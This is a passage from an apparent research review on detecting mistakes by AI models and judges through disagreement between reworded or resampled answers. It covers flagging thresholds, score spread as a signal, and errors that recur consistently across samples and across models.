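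| Flag questions with agreement below | Wrong choices flagged | Right choices flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 7 of 13 | 8 of 166 |
| 70% | 12 of 13 | 19 of 166 |
| 85% | 12 of 13 | 39 of 166 |

At a threshold of 70%, someone would check 31 questions and find 12 of the 13 mistakes. This is a good result, but 13 mistakes are too few to choose a threshold reliably. Rajamohan and colleagues argue that resampling measures only how certain the model is about one wording, while rewording measures how certain it is about the underlying question, but they did not test resampling. The results for GPT-6.2 Astra in *Humanity's First Exam* support their argument, since the model often failed one version of a question on every try but solved related versions.

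The spread of numerical scores can be a weaker signal. In Lail and Markham's experiment, it separated wrong choices from right ones with an AUROC of only 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. If a judge consistently prefers the wrong reply, there is no spread to reveal the error.

The thirteenth mistake in the rewording test had agreement above 85%, so even the strictest of the three thresholds missed it. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports that models acting as agents can also behave consistently on hard tasks because they keep making the same mistake. In *Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs* (2026), five answers to the same prompt often agreed on the same error. The researchers tested this only on 181 questions their models had already failed, so the finding shows that such errors exist but not how common they are.

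This problem may be relatively larger in stronger models. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that as models grow, errors that vary between samples become much rarer, while errors that recur in every sample stay as common or become more common. All four types of detection method tested performed poorly on the recurring errors. Because these errors often differ between models, the paper also used evidence from a second model's internal activity, which significantly improved detection in all three model families. But a second model cannot reveal errors that both models share.
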